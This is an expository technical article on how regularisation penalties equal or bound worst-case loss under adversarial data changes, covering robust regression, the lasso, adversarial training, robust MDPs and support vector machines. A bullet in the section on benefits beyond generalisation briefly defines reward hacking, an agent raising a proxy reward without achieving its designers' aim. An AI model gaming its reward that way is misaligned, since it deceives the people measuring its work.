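# Robustness as a benefit of regularisation in supervised and reinforcement learning

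## What robust and regularised objectives are

In machine learning, regularisation usually means adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The standard reason is to reduce overfitting, where a model follows its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Robust optimisation comes from control engineering and mathematical programming, and aims to choose decisions that stay good when the numbers behind them are wrong. Many familiar penalties equal the most harm an adversary could do by altering the data within stated limits, while others approximate that harm or give an upper bound on it. Where such a link holds, a penalty adopted to improve predictions also protects against specific changes to the data that one can identify.

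### Training loss, held-out error and penalties

Supervised learning fits a model to examples, each of them an input x with a target t, the answer the model should give. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, start from the quantity one would like to minimise, the average error over the whole distribution from which examples come. Nobody has that distribution. Training therefore minimises the average error over the n examples at hand, the training loss, and a regularised objective adds a penalty to it:

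$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big(f_w(x_i),t_i\big) + \lambda R(w).$$

Here f_w is the model with adjustable weights w, E measures the error of a prediction against its target, R is the regulariser, and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty strength. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. The held-out error is the average error, without the penalty, on examples not used in training, and it is used to check whether the penalty helped. A model overfits when its held-out error is much higher than its training loss.

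Kukačka and colleagues use "regularisation" more broadly, for any supplementary technique meant to improve test results, including adding distorted copies of the training data and even the choice of network architecture. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing penalties with adversaries, because both the penalty and the worst case can be written as formulas.

### Robust objectives

Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, describe uncertainty by a set of possible values and not by probabilities. The decision-maker picks the solution whose worst result over that set is best:

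$$\min_w \; \max_{d \in \mathcal{U}} \; L(w;\, z+d).$$

The unmodified data, z, are called the nominal data. The adversary may add any change d from the uncertainty set 𝒰, and L is the resulting loss. Very often 𝒰 consists of every d whose norm (a measure of its length) is at most r, called the radius.

Choosing the radius means choosing how much ordinary performance to give up. Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate this with an investor who wants a portfolio that loses no money for any returns in the set. As a rough rule, a bigger set lowers both the expected return and the chance of a loss. Sometimes the radius also bounds the probability of violating a constraint. Suppose the uncertain coefficients of a linear constraint have a known mean and covariance but an unknown distribution. A solution that satisfies the constraint throughout a Euclidean set of radius Δ, scaled by the covariance,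 then violates it with probability at most 1/(1+Δ²), which is ten per cent at Δ = 3. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) treats the radius as a regularisation parameter that reflects confidence in the nominal distribution. As the radius approaches zero, the problem reduces to the nominal one, and as it grows without limit, the nominal distribution stops mattering.

The adversary can change different things in different fields. In adversarial training, it alters the inputs a model trains on to raise the model's loss, and the radius is called the adversarial budget. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result that links adversarial training for two-class problems to a penalty on the length, in a certain sense, of the boundary between the classes. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the adversary replaces the observed data distribution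 with another within a set distance. In other fields, it alters a network's weights, or the rewards and dynamics that an agent faces.

All of these objectives take a lot of computation to minimise, because an algorithm has to solve the inner maximum again for every candidate w. Bertsimas and colleagues note that the robust version of a convex problem is in general intractable, even though the nominal version is easy to solve. A formula that removes the maximum is therefore useful for practical reasons alone.

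### The dual-norm identity

Most of the known formulas rest on one short identity. Suppose a model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, and an adversary adds d to the input. The prediction moves by w·d, and one wants to know how large w·d can get when d has norm at most r. Define the dual norm of w as the largest inner product it can have with a vector of norm at most one:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u.$$

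Every d of norm at most r is r times some u of norm at most one, and w·(ru) = r(w·u). The factor r comes out of the maximum, which leaves

$$\max_{\|d\|\le r} w\cdot d \;=\; r\,\|w\|_*.$$

If w = (3, 4) and the adversary's change d has Euclidean length at most r = 0.1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits w·d to the product of the two lengths, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The adversary reaches this limit by choosing d in the direction of w, since d = (0.06, 0.08) gives w·d = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. The Euclidean norm is thus its own dual, which eCampusOntario's *Dual Norm* derives from the same inequality.

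If we instead measure d by its largest absolute coordinate, the adversary may move each input by up to 0.1 independently. The worst choice is (0.1, 0.1), which does 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of damage, or 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. (For a negative weight, the adversary would flip the sign of that coordinate.) If the 0.1 had to cover the total movement across both coordinates, the adversary would use all of it on the larger weight and do 0.4 of damage. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coordinates, and *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) gives the general rule that its dual is the ℓp* norm, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. The form of the penalty therefore depends on the shape of the adversary's set, while the radius determines its strength.

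Some uncertainty sets are not balls. For those one needs the support function, which keeps the maximum and drops the norm:

$$\sigma_{\mathcal{U}}(w) = \max_{d\in\mathcal{U}} w\cdot d.$$

The dual norm is the support function of the unit ball (Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg, 2021). Support functions are more general than norms, which matters when the adversary can push in only one direction. Suppose each input can fall by up to 0.1 but never rise. The support function is then 0 at w = (3, 4), because the adversary cannot raise the prediction, and 0.7 at w = (−3, −4). No norm can take these values, because a norm gives w and −w the same length. A support function is always convex in w because it is a maximum of linear functions, so it is a comparatively easy penalty to minimise.

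### Exact links, approximate links and bounds

The weighted sum gives the model's prediction, and training minimises a loss computed from that prediction. How tightly robustness and regularisation are linked therefore depends on how the loss changes when the prediction shifts.

If w is still (3, 4), the adversary has a Euclidean radius of 0.1, and the model's error (target minus prediction) on one example is 1, then the adversary can push the prediction 0.5 further from the target. With absolute error as the loss, the worst loss is 1.5. In general, the worst absolute error for radius r is |e| + r‖w‖_* for any error e and weights w. The link is exact because the penalty equals the worst-case increase in the loss at every w. The robust and regularised objectives therefore have the same minimisers, a theorem about one holds for the other, and the radius gives the penalty strength. Bertsimas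 and Copenhaver stress that the link also shows which changes a penalty protects against. The link covers only those changes, and it concerns only the data in the objective, so showing that the penalty protects against changes to future inputs requires a further argument or an experiment.

With the squared error the same adversary drives the loss from 1 to 1.5² = 2.25. The natural penalty here is the radius times the dual norm of the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input. The gradient has length 2 × 1 × 5 = 10, so the penalised loss is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is 0.25 too low. Shrink the radius to 0.01 and the true worst case is 1.1025 against a penalised loss of 1.10. The gap has fallen a hundredfold while the radius fell tenfold. That is the mark of an approximate link, and *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) states it for smooth losses in general. When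 the adversary may move every data point by up to ε, the worst-case average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n F(w,x_i) \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x F(w,x_i)\|_* \;+\; o(\varepsilon),$$

where F is the loss on one example and o(ε) stands for a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. An approximate link licenses conclusions about small radii. It gives no guarantee at any particular radius until somebody bounds the remainder, and a radius large enough to matter in practice may be large enough to spoil the approximation.

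A bound is an even weaker relationship between the two objectives. Suppose the adversary has the Euclidean radius of 0.1 but the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of absolute weights. For w = (3, 4), the penalty is 0.7 and the damage is 0.5. The sum of absolute weights is never smaller than the Euclidean length, so the penalty is always at least as large as the damage, and a low penalised loss proves that the worst-case loss is low too. A penalty of 0.1 times the largest absolute weight, 0.4 here, is never larger than the damage. A high penalised loss then proves that the worst-case loss is high, but a low one doesn't prove that it is low.

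Upper bounds are also easy to obtain. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that in linear regression, for any loss that obeys the triangle inequality, some penalty bounds the worst-case loss over every closed and bounded set of changes to the inputs. They also show that when the penalised objective does not exactly equal the worst-case loss, the robust and penalised problems may share no minimiser at any positive penalty strength. A bound therefore supports a guarantee about a model one already has, but not the claim that training with the penalty is equivalent to training against the adversary.

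The link between robust and regularised objectives can depend on the loss, even for the same kind of adversary. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, considers adversaries who shift probability mass subject to a limit on the average distance moved. For convex losses, the worst-case loss equals the nominal loss plus a penalty on the loss's steepest rate of change. For losses in general, the survey describes the two only as closely related.

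### Agents that choose in sequence

In reinforcement learning an agent acts repeatedly and learns from rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, measure a policy by its value function, the expected total of future rewards from each starting state:

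$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum. The Bellman update takes any guess v at the value function and replaces it with one step of reward plus the discounted guess for the state that follows:

$$(T^\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

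Suppose a single state gives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. Starting from a guess of 0, the updates give 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approach the true value of 10, because each one removes a tenth of the remaining gap. To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, the algorithm also maximises over policies at each update. In a robust MDP, an adversary picks the rewards and transition probabilities from a set around the nominal ones, so each update includes a minimum over that set. In a regularised MDP, each update instead subtracts a function of the policy.

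That function is often built from entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi_s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s).$$

With two actions, policy entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for an even split, about 0.33 for a 90–10 split, and 0 for a policy that always takes the same action. State entropy applies the same formula to the share of an agent's visits that go to each state. The two can differ because an agent that picks its actions at random may still spend most of its time in one part of its environment.

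The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy departs from a reference distribution d over the same actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,d) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{d(a)}.$$

The KL divergence of a policy from a reference policy is zero when the two agree and infinite when the policy takes an action that the reference never takes. The divergence of the 90–10 policy from an even reference is 0.37, but swapping their roles gives 0.51, so the order matters.

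### Benefits beyond generalisation

Held-out error can fail to reveal any of a model's fragility. Suppose a linear model reads two thermometers that agree in every training and held-out example. The weights (3, 4) and (50, −43) both multiply the shared reading by 7, so they give identical predictions on these examples and have the same training loss and held-out error. If each thermometer then drifts by up to 0.1, the prediction changes by at most 0.7 with the weights (3, 4) but by as much as 9.3 with (50, −43).

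A benefit beyond generalisation is a gain on some yardstick other than average error on fresh data from the training distribution. An exact link settles worst-case performance over its own uncertainty set, by definition. The other yardsticks need their own proof or measurement:

- Worst-case performance is the loss under the most harmful change in the stated set. Experimenters often report the loss under the strongest attack they could find, which may understate it.
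- Sparsity is the number of weights that end at exactly zero, and so the number of inputs a user can ignore.
- Penalty strength may become easier to choose. The usual method is to try many values and keep the one with the lowest held-out error, whereas someone who knows how inaccurate the measurements are can set a radius directly.
- Rare groups can fare badly under a model whose average error is excellent, so one measures the error on each group separately.
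- Transfer to new tasks means performance on a task other than the one in training, with or without some further training.
- Computing time counts when a penalty stands in for a worst-case calculation. Derman and colleagues, for example, time both on the same planning problem.
- Performance in changed environments is the reward an agent collects when the dynamics differ from those it trained on, say because a robot carries a heavier load.
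- Resistance to reward hacking matters when the agent trains on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. Reward hacking is raising the proxy without achieving the aim behind it, and detecting it takes a second measure that the agent did not train on.

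## Linear regression with uncertain inputs

Linear regression has exact links between penalties and errors in a whole table of inputs, as long as the fit is measured by the length of the list of prediction errors, not its square. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs and whose columns are the features (input variables such as age or blood pressure), and let t be the vector of targets. For weights w, the residual e = t − Xw lists the model's errors on the n examples. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the shortest residual. Minimising the squared length gives the same weights, but squaring does make a difference once a penalty or an adversary is added.

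### One error budget for the whole table

In 1997 El Ghaoui and Lebret asked how to fit such a model when the recorded data are wrong by an unknown but limited amount. Suppose an adversary may add to X any error matrix D whose Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most r. The residual becomes e − Dw, and two inequalities limit its length:

$$\|e-Dw\| \;\le\; \|e\|+\|Dw\| \;\le\; \|e\|+r\|w\|.$$

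The left inequality is the triangle inequality. The right one holds because each entry of Dw is the inner product of a row of D with w, so its absolute value is at most the length of that row times ‖w‖. Squaring these bounds and summing over the rows gives ‖Dw‖ ≤ r‖w‖.

To reach the limit, the adversary needs Dw to point directly away from e, and needs every row of D to line up with w. One matrix does both:

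$$D=-\frac{r}{\|e\|\,\|w\|}\,e\,w^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \max_{\|D\|_F\le r}\|t-(X+D)w\| = \|e\|+r\|w\|.$$

Take the residual (3, 4), the weights (3, 4) and r = 0.1. The recipe gives

$$D=-\begin{pmatrix}0.036&0.048\\0.048&0.064\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of D add up to 0.01, so the adversary has used the whole budget. Multiplying D by w gives (−0.3, −0.4), so the residual grows to (3.3, 4.4) and its length rises from 5 to 5.5, which is 5 + 0.1 × 5.

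El Ghaoui and Lebret's version, as Bertsimas and colleagues recount it, also lets the adversary corrupt the targets within the same budget. The penalty is then r√(‖w‖² + 1), because the targets enter the residual with a coefficient of size one, whatever the weights. In the example, the worst-case residual length rises only slightly, to 5.51.

The penalty r‖w‖ also covers a larger set of errors than the Frobenius limit allows. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the penalty stays the same when the limit applies instead to the largest singular value of D, which is the most D can stretch any vector of length one. This limit lets the adversary make errors of size r in many directions at once, but that does no more harm because the worst matrix above stretches vectors in only one direction.

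Ridge regression minimises ‖e‖² + λ‖w‖². Setting the gradients of the two objectives to zero shows that a ridge solution with nonzero weights and residual also solves the robust problem with radius r = λ‖w‖/‖e‖. After fitting a ridge regression, one can therefore calculate the bound on input error for which it is optimal. Because the formula uses the fitted weights and residual, it can't give the λ for a chosen radius before fitting.

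### Separate limits for each feature

A single budget for the table is a strange model of many real datasets. If a blood test is accurate and a questionnaire isn't, one would rather limit the errors column by column. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the adversary add to the column of feature j any error δ_j of Euclidean length at most c_j, whatever it does to the other columns. The total shift in the residual is the sum of the w_jδ_j, so the triangle inequality limits the damage to the sum of c_j|w_j|. The adversary attains this by pointing every column's error along the residual, with the sign that makes it longer:

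$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|\le c_j}\|t-(X+D)w\| = \|e\|+\sum_j c_j|w_j|.$$

When the limits are equal for all features, this is a lasso penalty added to an unsquared loss. In the running example with c = 0.1 for both features, the adversary adds (−0.06, −0.08) to each column. The residual becomes (3.42, 4.56), which has length 5.7 = 5 + 0.1 × 7.

The limits c_j can be chosen from what is known about the measurement error instead of by trial and error. If the error's distribution is known, Xu and colleagues propose choosing c_j so that the error exceeds it only with some small probability. If only its mean and covariance are known, they give a convex program that bounds this probability over every distribution with those moments.

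They also use the adversary to explain why the lasso sets weights to exactly zero. Suppose three examples have targets (2, 1, 0), one feature takes the values (1, 0, 0), and another takes the values (0.06, 0.08, 1). Ordinary least squares gives the second feature a weight of about 0.08. An adversary with c = 0.1 can subtract (0.06, 0.08, 0) from the second feature's column, which leaves (0, 0, 1). That column is orthogonal to the targets and the first feature, so any weight on it lengthens the residual.

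This attack is enough to show that the robust solution drops the second feature. For any weights, the worst case is at least as bad as the result under this attack (with the worst error still added to the first feature). Under the attack, setting the second weight to zero never makes the result worse. Once that weight is zero, errors in the second feature have no effect, so the result under the attack is the true worst case. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that a feature gets zero weight if an allowed error would make it orthogonal to the targets and to all the features still in use.

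The Frobenius adversary can't produce this effect. In its worst-case matrix, the error in each column is proportional to that feature's weight, so a feature with a tiny weight has a tiny error and remains somewhat useful. With separate limits, the adversary can perturb column j by the full c_j, however small the weight is.

The argument concerns features that are nearly useless in the sample at hand. It doesn't prove that the features the model keeps are the ones that generate the targets, and Xu and colleagues deliberately assume no such generating model. They also prove that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions can't be stable, where stability means that removing one training example barely changes the loss of the fitted model. An algorithm can therefore protect against errors in the columns and still be highly sensitive to which examples are in the table.

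Robustness also gives a new proof that the lasso is consistent, meaning that its prediction error approaches that of the best linear model as the data grow. The proof requires n·c^(k+1) to grow without bound as the limit c shrinks, where k is the number of features. With ten features, c must therefore shrink more slowly than n^(−1/11), which is far too slow to be useful for choosing a penalty.

### The square-root lasso

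Dividing the column-wise objective by √n turns the length of the residual into the root mean squared error. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, study this estimator for a purely statistical reason. They assume that the targets come from a linear model with independent noise of standard deviation σ, that only s of the k features matter, and that k may far exceed n. They then minimise

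$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (t_i-w\cdot x_i)^2}\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_j|w_j|.$$

Consider the case where no feature matters, so that the targets are pure noise and the right answer is w = 0. The estimator returns zero if the penalty is steeper than the loss at that point in every coordinate. For the ordinary lasso, with its squared loss, the slope along feature j is twice the average product of the feature and the noise. Double the noise and the slope doubles, so the penalty has to double as well. Taking the square root divides that slope by the size of the noise itself, and σ cancels. The two recommended penalties are

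$$\lambda_{\text{lasso}} = 2c\,\sigma\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2k}\Big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{root}} = c\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2k}\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ gives quantiles of the normal distribution and each feature has a mean square of one. Belloni and colleagues recommend c = 1.1 and α = 0.05. For 100 examples and 500 features, the square-root lasso then needs λ ≈ 43 whatever the noise. The lasso needs about 86σ, which leaves its user to guess an upper limit on σ or to estimate σ from a preliminary fit. When features outnumber examples, that estimate is itself a hard problem.

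Under conditions that rule out extreme correlation among the features, the distance between the estimated and true weights is at most of order σ√(s log(2k/α)/n), the same rate as for a lasso tuned with knowledge of σ. The noise need not be normal, and the optimisation problem remains convex.

The statistical formula sets the radius high enough to outweigh chance correlations with noise in the targets, so the resulting penalty should not be read as an estimate of measurement error. In Xu and colleagues' terms, λ = 43 with n = 100 corresponds to a column limit of about 4.3, while each column has length 10. Read as measurement error, this would mean that every feature could be wrong by 43 per cent. With 10,000 examples and the same 500 features, the figure falls to about 4 per cent, although the instruments are no more accurate. A radius based on the accuracy of the inputs would stay the same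 as more data arrive. The equality holds for both radii, but a user has to decide which purpose the penalty serves.

### When the equality fails

Each derivation so far relied on the adversary being able to push the residual straight along its own direction with the full force of the budget. If the shape of the error set prevents this, the penalty is only a bound. Bertsimas and Copenhaver work out when it is exact for losses that measure the residual by its ℓp norm, given at least two examples:

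| Limit on the error matrix | The link is exact for |
|---|---|
| ℓq norm of all its entries | p = 1, p = q and p = ∞ |
| Any ℓq norm of its singular values | p = 1, p = 2 and p = ∞ |
| ℓq norm of each row (one example) | p = 1 and p = ∞ |
| ℓp norm of each column (one feature) | every p |

When every entry of the table may be wrong by up to r, say because all the values are rounded, and the loss is the Euclidean length of the residual, no penalty that depends on the weights alone can equal the worst-case increase in loss. For example, with the weights (3, 4) and r = 0.1, the adversary can enlarge each example's error by 0.7. The residual (3, 4) becomes (3.7, 4.7), and its length rises by 0.98, from 5 to 5.98. With the same weights and radius, the residual (5, 0) becomes (5.7, 0.7), and its length rises by 0.74, from 5 to 5.74.

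This leaves only two bounds on the damage, r times the sum of absolute weights and √n times that amount, which differ by a factor of 100 with 10,000 examples. The same problem affects Bertsimas and Copenhaver's account of the elastic net, which combines the ridge-type and lasso penalties. They describe the lasso part as protection against errors with a cap on every entry, but by their later theorem such a cap gives only a bound. Capping every column instead restores the equality.

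### A separate budget for each example

Rounding errors are a case of adversarial training, in which the adversary may change each example by up to r regardless of what it does to the others. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, start from the dual-norm identity, which turns the worst-case average squared error into

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|e_i|+r\|w\|_*\big)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i e_i^2 \;+\; 2r\|w\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_i|e_i| \;+\; r^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

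The formula is exact, but it doesn't split into a loss plus a penalty on the weights, because the middle term multiplies the norm of the weights by the average absolute error. The penalty therefore becomes lighter as the fit improves.

In practice the results can closely resemble those of the lasso or ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the fitted weights against the penalty strength for 442 diabetes patients and ten variables. When the adversary could move each input coordinate by up to r, the curves were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's. A Euclidean adversary gave curves close to those of ridge regression, except that large radii set every weight to zero, which ridge never does. They also prove that, for positive targets, centred features and small enough weights, the solutions coincide with those of the lasso or ridge at some penalty strength, though no formula converts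 between the radius and that strength.

The methods part ways when there are more features than examples. Many weight vectors then interpolate the data, meaning that they fit every training example exactly. Ridge regression approaches the interpolating solution of smallest norm only as its penalty goes to zero. Adversarial training reaches it at a positive radius. A single example shows why. Let the target be 1, let the input x have length 1, and write w = ax for a between 0 and 1. The worst absolute error is

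$$(1-a)+ra = 1-(1-r)a,$$

a straight line in a. For any r below 1 the best choice is a = 1, a perfect fit, and for any r above 1 it is a = 0. Ridge regression would give a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes gradually.

With n examples, the threshold radius is 1/(n‖v‖_∞), where v maximises v·t among vectors for which Xᵀv has norm at most one in the adversary's norm. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the interpolator of smallest dual norm solves the adversarial problem exactly when the radius is at most this threshold. In simulations, including one with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius. Training with any small radius in this regime therefore gives the same model, which reproduces all the noise in the training targets.

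However, a model that interpolates its training data can still be robust. For fixed weights, an attack of size r′ on new inputs raises the root mean squared error by at most r′‖w‖_*, and this interpolator has the smallest dual norm of any weights that fit the data exactly. In the experiments, its robustness improved as features were added. The guarantee depends on the attack being measured in the same norm as in training. If the interpolator instead has the smallest Euclidean norm and the attacker can change every coordinate separately, the bound grows with the square root of the number of features, and adding features can make the model more vulnerable.

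Like the square-root lasso, adversarial training lets one choose the penalty strength without knowing the noise. The formula above suggests the reason: the average absolute error multiplies the norm of the weights, so the effective penalty rises and falls with the noise by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for the coordinate-wise adversary that holds for any radius above

$$3\,\frac{\|X^{\top}\varepsilon\|_\infty}{\|\varepsilon\|_1},$$

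where ε is the vector of noise in the targets. Rescaling the noise changes the numerator and denominator equally. With normal noise, a radius proportional to √(log k / n) is enough, and the average squared prediction error then shrinks at least as fast as σ√(log k / n), the same rate that they give for a lasso with known σ. For large enough n this radius is above the interpolation threshold, so the recommendation doesn't lead to fitting the noise.

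They tried the recipe on a wheat dataset, predicting a trait of the plants from their genes. The true noise is unobserved, so they computed the radius from random normal numbers. The resulting model predicted about as well as a lasso whose penalty was tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data. Tuning still mattered in other comparisons. With 1,000 genetic features, the best-tuned lasso and adversarial models clearly beat the interpolator, though the difference faded as the number of features grew. In the simulated attacks, the best training radius was not always the radius of the attack at test time, so even a user who knows the attack radius may do better training with a different one.

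### Sharing the budget between examples

The square-root lasso and adversarial training arrive at noise-free tuning by different routes, and Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that both belong to one family. They begin with a distributionally robust problem that uses the p-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move. Their main theorem turns it into adversarial training with a flexible budget b_i for each example:

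$$\max_{b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|e_i|+b_i\|w\|_*\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad b_i\ge 0,\;\; \Big(\frac1n\sum_i b_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le r.$$

At p = ∞ the adversary can change each example by at most r, which is ordinary adversarial training. At p = 2 only the root mean square of the changes is limited to r, and the adversary does best by changing each example in proportion to its error. The worst-case mean squared error is then (RMSE + r‖w‖_*)², where RMSE is the root mean squared error on the original data. If the size of a change is measured by its largest coordinate, this has the same minimisers as the square-root lasso. For p below 2 the worst case is infinite, because the adversary can move a little probability very far, and squared error grows with the square of the distance while the constraint grows only with its pth power.

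The difference between separate and pooled budgets is largest when a few examples dominate the error. With residuals (5, 0), weights (3, 4) and r = 0.1 in the Euclidean norm, separate budgets raise the mean squared error from 12.5 to 15.25. Pooling raises it to 16.29, because the adversary leaves the perfectly fitted example unchanged and uses the whole budget on the other.

Stefansson and colleagues prove that the properties of the cases p = 2 and p = ∞ hold for every p between them. With a radius proportional to √(log k / n), chosen without reference to σ, the average squared prediction error on the training inputs shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The rate improves to 1/n if the true weights are sparse, the features aren't too strongly correlated, and the adversary's limit applies to each coordinate separately. They also extend the interpolation result to the square-root lasso, which fits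 the training data exactly at small positive radii when features outnumber examples. Its threshold is at least as high as the one for adversarial training, so it typically starts reproducing noise first as the radius falls.

These problems are convex, but *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) describes solving them as still quite inefficient compared with the specialised algorithms that compute all lasso solutions at once. Stefansson and colleagues offer two solvers. One reformulates the min–max problem and solves it with general-purpose software. The other repeats three quick steps: compute the adversary's best budgets for the current weights, replace the sum of absolute weights with a weighted sum of squares, and solve the resulting weighted ridge regression. In their tests, the two solvers reached nearly identical prediction errors, and the ridge-based one was faster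 on larger samples, especially at p = 2 and p = ∞.

Their simulations used p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞, with ten runs per setting. With ten independent features, five of which mattered, the error fell at the predicted rate of 1/n. With two features correlated strongly enough to break the theorem's condition, it fell at 1/√n. Both experiments add noise to the targets and leave the inputs intact, so they test the statistical rates but not the protection against wrong inputs. The choice of p made little difference to the error in either experiment, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether it would matter in other problems.

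## Support vector machines and logistic regression under shifted data

Classifiers predict a category instead of a number. For two standard linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression, the usual norm penalty can again equal the most harm an adversary could do by moving the training inputs. Let the label t be +1 for one category and −1 for the other. The classifier computes a score, w·x + b, and predicts the label with the same sign. The margin m is the label times the score, so it is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises by one for every unit the margin falls below 1.

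### One movement budget for all the points

Suppose that no linear classifier can separate the two categories in the training data perfectly. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that for every w and b

$$\max_{\sum_i\|d_i\|\le r}\;\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1-t_i(w\cdot(x_i+d_i)+b)\big) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,1-m_i)\;+\;r\|w\|_*.$$

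The left side has no penalty but includes an adversary who can move the inputs by a total distance of r, divided among them in any way. The right side is a support vector machine with a norm penalty. Most software squares the norm, which gives the same set of solutions but at different penalty strengths.

The proof first bounds the rise in total hinge loss, then shows that the adversary can reach the bound. With w = (3, 4), Euclidean distances and a total budget of 0.2, moving a point by a distance D changes its score by at most 5D, and its hinge loss can't rise by more than its margin falls. The total loss therefore rises by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, however the adversary divides the budget among the points. The adversary can reach this limit by moving a single misclassified point, such as a positive example with a score of −0.5 and a loss of 1.5. Moving it by (−0.12, −0.16) uses the whole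 budget, lowers the score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0 and raises the loss to 2.5.

The worst attack can be made by moving one point, so an adversary limited to a single point does just as much damage. The allowed moves can form any bounded set whose support function takes the same value at w and −w, not just a norm ball, and the support function then replaces r‖w‖_*. The symmetry matters because the adversary lowers the score of a positive example but raises that of a negative one.

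Separate budgets allow much more total movement. If each of 1,000 points could move by 0.2, the total could reach 200, and the penalty could be up to 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for ordinary noise, which rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once. They cite work by Trafalis and Gilbert in which ordinary penalised classifiers often did better under such noise than classifiers trained against separate budgets.

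The adversary can raise the loss by the full penalty only if some point has a margin of at most 1. If a point's margin is larger, some of the adversary's movement falls on the flat part of the hinge and doesn't raise the loss. Non-separable data always contain a point with a small enough margin, because every w and b misclassifies at least one point, but separable data may not. If every margin is at least 2, the adversary in the example can lower one of them to no less than 1, so the loss stays at zero while the penalty is still 1.0. The penalty is then only an upper bound on the increase in loss. The robust and regularised problems can also have different solutions. If the categories are far enough apart, many classifiers have zero loss under every allowed attack and all of them solve the robust problem, whereas the penalty favours small weights.

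This exception is common in practice. A kernel machine applies a linear classifier to transformed inputs Φ(x), and its kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). With the popular Gaussian kernel, the transformed data are always separable, so Xu and colleagues can give only the upper bound in that case.

### Does robustness explain generalisation?

Xu and colleagues also present robustness as the reason that penalised support vector machines generalise well. Their argument is a new proof that these machines are consistent, which here means that their error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. It treats the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. Match each test example with a training example that has the same label and lies within a distance c, using no example twice. A matched test example is then a training example that has moved by at most c,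 so its hinge loss is at most c‖w‖ higher. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the share of errors on the test set is at most

$$\gamma \;+\; c\|w\| \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,1-m_i),$$

where γ is the share of test examples without a match. To show that γ vanishes as the data grow, Xu and colleagues cut the input space into cells so small that any two points in a cell lie within c of each other. With enough data, the training and test sets put nearly equal numbers of examples in each cell. Letting c shrink slowly enough then gives consistency, provided that the kernel is rich enough and that a small move of an input causes only a small move of its transform.

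A counterexample supports their view. Let the kernel be 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any change to an input, however small, then moves its transform by √2. The penalty still protects against small changes to the transformed inputs, but no new input is close to a training input in that space. The classifier gives every new input the same label, and its test error can stay at 50 per cent however strong the penalty is. A norm penalty therefore isn't enough for generalisation unless it also protects against small changes to the original inputs.

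But the proof doesn't establish that robustness explains results on real data, because consistency can also be proved from other properties. Steinwart had already proved it in 2005 using the complexity and stability of the classifiers, and Xu and colleagues replace only one of the four steps in his proof. Their bound also requires very large samples. With ten features between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5, their construction has about 565 million cells, and the bound can't limit γ to 0.1 without more than 300 billion examples. It therefore can't explain why support vector machines do well on far smaller datasets.

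### The cost of moving probability mass

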